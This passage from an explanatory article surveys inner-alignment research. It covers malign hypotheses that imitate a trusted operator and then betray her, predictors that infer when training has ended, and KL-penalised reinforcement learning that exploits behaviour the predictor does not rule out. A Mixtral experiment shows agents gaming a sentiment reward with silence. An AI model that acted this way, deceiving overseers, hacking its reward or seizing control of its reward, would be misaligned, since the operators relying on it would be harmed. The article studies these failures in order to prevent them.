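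Cohen answered that agents could not look for a moment when the model would not ask Ana, because their betrayal would itself create the disagreement that makes it ask. This is correct as long as Ana answers every question, but any real person has a limit on how many they will answer, so Christiano's reasoning applies. Cohen said he was more concerned with the long-run share of questions that people would tolerate than with the total number.

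Hubinger suggested that malign hypotheses could cooperate by copying Ana perfectly until the true hypothesis dropped out, then betraying the operator together. But a hypothesis that copies Ana perfectly gains no weight relative to the true one, so waiting could help only if the operator set α too high at the start. Cohen and colleagues admit that they can offer no general guidance on estimating w.

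Even a manageable number of questions could come at a bad time. Christiano asked whether waiting is safe when many systems might stop at once for the same reason. If the 40 control rooms with copies of Ana's model faced the same storm, she would get the same kind of question from nearly all of them within minutes. Agents who wanted only to disrupt the grid could cause this deliberately, although their hypothesis would lose weight with each observed answer.

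### Building a cautious imitator from neural networks

The algorithm keeps up to 1/α hypotheses and compares them on every question, whereas ordinary training produces a single network. Hubinger objected that the paper had assumed the whole problem away. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that updating the weights of hypotheses can itself select one with hostile aims, and that the algorithm prevents this with some probability. Hubinger then withdrew the objection and said he was much more excited about the research. He still expected engineers to use gradient descent, because it finds a good model with far less computation than searching through every candidate model.

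Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and measuring how well they agree. Hubinger thought that networks trained the same way would behave too much alike for this to work. Another participant in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* worried that the networks could share strange errors, with none of them modeling the demonstrator accurately. Cohen agreed that this could happen and claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning. If ten networks all learned to be reckless at night, they would agree, so the model wouldn't ask Ana any night-time questions.

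Kosoy also proposed teaching a network when to abstain. Engineers would generate many artificial worlds from a prior that favours simple ones. They would reward the network for good predictions, penalise it for confident errors, and give it nothing for abstaining. Mistakes in training would do no harm, and a malign subprogram would have too little information about the real world to plan an attack on it. A network that almost never made false predictions in the artificial worlds should rarely make them in the real one.

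Hubinger replied that a useful system would need text from the real world. From that text it could work out the date, or whether people had solved some famously hard mathematical problem, and so infer that training was over. They eventually traced their disagreement to the paper's assumption that the real world is effectively another sample from the prior used in training, in which case the network can't tell it apart from training. Hubinger doubted that this would be true of any system capable enough to be useful. Kosoy replied that Hubinger was then really objecting to the assumption that the prior includes the truth, not to the use of neural networks.

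### Why staying close to a predictor may not be enough

So far the model has only had to imitate Ana. An operator might want a system that outperforms her, for example by finding the cheapest way to route power. Operators can train such a system by reinforcement learning, and a common precaution is to penalise it for departing from a predictive model of trusted people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell show that this precaution can fail even if the predictive model is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

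The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which here measures how unlikely the system's behaviour would be under the imitator. If the system always takes an action that the imitator would take with probability 1/1,024, the penalty is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

A system can stay close to the imitator without staying close to Ana. Suppose Ana would never disconnect a hospital, but the imitator has too little evidence to rule out that she would, and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A system that behaves exactly like the imitator has a penalty of zero. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against Ana, because she would never do what the system sometimes does.

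The paper's main theorem concerns the first occurrence of some event E, such as the first storm in which three particular lines fail. Let U be the goal that the system maximises, and let v be any score below the best one it could expect. There is then a policy whose expected score is above v and whose total penalty, in bits, is less than

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ).

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability the imitator's prior gave to everything that has happened so far, and d is the fixed length of the code for searching through plans. The penalty is therefore small if the goal and the event are easy to describe, no matter how safely the people in the record behaved.

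In the proof, each of the imitator's hypotheses about Ana has a counterpart that copies it until E happens and then pursues U. If the added instructions take 60 bits, the counterpart has 2^(−60) of the original's weight. Since E has never happened, the record cannot change this ratio. Together, the counterparts hold at least about 2^(−60) of the imitator's total weight.

This share is far too small to matter if the operator only samples answers from the imitator. But an optimiser can search for the behaviour that scores best and adopt it for a one-time penalty of about 60 bits. Averaged over the next million decisions, that is 0.00006 bits per decision. This argument doesn't depend on simulating agents or a distant universe, so most objections to Christiano's argument do not apply to it.

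More training data helps only because simple events that have never happened become rarer. The paper proves that the description length of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It compares this to self-driving car companies still encountering new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

The claim that the high-scoring policy is dangerous depends on assuming, separately from the theorem, that the goal is slightly wrong and that pursuing it to the limit would do harm, for instance because the system could get the highest score by taking control of its own reward.

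### The experiment with a silent teacher

The researchers tested part of this argument on Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available language model. One copy of the model wrote the student's side of a conversation. The agent they trained wrote the teacher's side, and its reward was higher when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The penalty compared the agent with the original Mixtral model. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

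The researchers gave each agent a total budget for the conversation, which it could not exceed, whereas most developers add a fixed penalty for each token. They trained four agents with a budget of 10 nats (about 14 bits) and three with 20 nats (about 29 bits), and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned poorly.

The agents learned that when the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing too. The classifier treated an empty reply as neutral, which gave half the maximum reward, and empty replies left room for many more turns. The agents with a 20-nat budget used much of it at the start to establish this pattern, and they also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Once the transcript contained several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agents with a 10-nat budget only partly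 managed the same strategy.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Which teacher was better | Which was more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model or 10-nat agent | Untrained model, 84.7% | Untrained model, 71.0% |
| Untrained model or 20-nat agent | Untrained model, 88.7% | Untrained model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent or 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

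Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make the agents behave more normally. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20, even though the average penalty per token was lower. The researchers conclude that developers should limit the total penalty rather than the penalty per token.

A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so they infer that the agent's behaviour is further from that of real people than from that of the base model. But nobody counted such conversations, and web text contains many broken transcripts.

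The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can exploit simple behaviour that a predictor does not rule out. It does not test whether near-optimal plans are simple in general. Silence was simple in this setting for reasons unrelated to the reward. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the experiment produced a rude teacher, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

### Measuring the penalty against the cautious imitator

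The paper proposes to fix this by measuring the penalty against the cautious imitator of 2021. As long as that imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never gives an action a higher probability than Ana does. The penalty for any behaviour is therefore at least as large as a penalty measured against Ana directly.

In the example, the averaged predictor assigns an 88% probability to approval of the dangerous change, so an optimiser that always approved would incur a penalty of only 0.18 bits. The cautious imitator assigns it 1%, so the penalty would be 6.6 bits, the same as if the optimiser were measured against Ana. If Ana would never take some action, its penalty is infinite and no budget allows it.

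The cautious imitator also assigns refusal a probability of only 1%, so refusing carries a penalty of 6.6 bits as well. An optimiser with a penalty limit below 6.6 bits could do neither and would have to ask Ana. The system must therefore be free to choose no action, and somebody must be available to choose for it. The paper accepts this requirement, and also accepts that the penalty may limit performance well above the human level. It aims for systems that are moderately better than people and not catastrophic.

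Nobody had tested the repair when the paper appeared, because nobody knew how to train a large model to behave like the cautious imitator. The researchers thought a group of networks might be a step toward this, but they were reluctant to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the important hypotheses.

### Safeguards that change the prior

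All of these methods need fewer resources if malign hypotheses start with less weight. Kosoy proposed a prior that removes the advantage agents gain by making their output easy to find. It first weights the possible physics of a world by description length, as the universal prior does. It then adds a large random machine that translates events in that world into the predictor's data. Honest hypotheses can use this machine to find Ana's keystrokes with little loss of weight, so agents gain little by writing her answers somewhere simple to describe.

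Christiano had considered something similar and found that a hypothesis could exploit it. Its physics could run every possible program, and the translating machine could select any of them. Kosoy answered that this selection would carry a substantial complexity penalty. Selecting a program of n bits requires one particular machine, and if the typical machine has m parts, the chance of getting that machine is roughly m^(−n). With a thousand parts, each bit of the program would add about ten bits to the penalty.

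Christiano worried more broadly that the universal prior has other flaws, such as its dependence on a programming language, and that agents could exploit any that remained. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless, though neither of them had a proof. Kosoy argued that agents who evolved in a universe that the flawed prior favours would tend to share the flaw and look for users in similar universes, which would make them worse at predicting ours.

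Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian* theory addresses the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list. Its hypotheses may describe only part of the world and assign no probabilities to the rest, for which the agent prepares for the worst case. The prior then needs a correct partial description of Ana instead of a complete one. Kosoy believes this would also resolve some of the philosophical problems about observers and simulations, but says details are missing. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether it would work. Malign hypotheses could still outweigh a correct partial description, and Kosoy expects any alignment method to need limits like ε and δ.

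Leake's alternative, a prior built from the user's beliefs, assumes that what the user says about her beliefs is mostly sound. In *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, Leake worries that "demons", a nickname for simulating agents and similar hostile processes, could dominate the AI's predictions of the user and of each step of her long reflection. If they did, adding constraints might not make the predictions safe. A commenter on the post warned that an AI which leaves too much without probabilities, as infra-Bayesian agents may, could be so uncertain that it does nothing, because some hypothesis would always make every action except doing nothing look bad.

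Bengio and colleagues have worked since 2025 on predictors that are not agents. Their honest predictor from 2026 still relies on a sound prior. Suppose the operator asks it whether a change will cause a blackout. The true hypothesis has one-ninth of the weight and gives a probability of 99%, while a malign hypothesis has the other eight-ninths and gives 1%. The predictor then reports 12%.

The operator could combine this predictor with the cautious imitator's rule and use the highest probability of a blackout that any plausible hypothesis gives. She would then see 99% and stop the change. But a single malign hypothesis could also block a harmless change by predicting a blackout. If the operator never makes a change when that hypothesis predicts a blackout, she never learns that the prediction was wrong, and the hypothesis keeps its weight.
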